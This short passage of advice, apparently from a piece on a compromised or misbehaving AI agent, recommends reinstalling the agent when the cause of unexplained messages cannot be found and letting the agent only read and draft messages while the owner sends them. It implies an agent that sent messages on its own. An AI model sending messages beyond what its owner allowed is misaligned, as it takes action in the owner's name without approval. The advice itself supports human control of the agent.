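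If the owner can't find out what caused the messages, a fresh installation is safer than a repair. At first, she can let the agent read and draft messages but send them herself.
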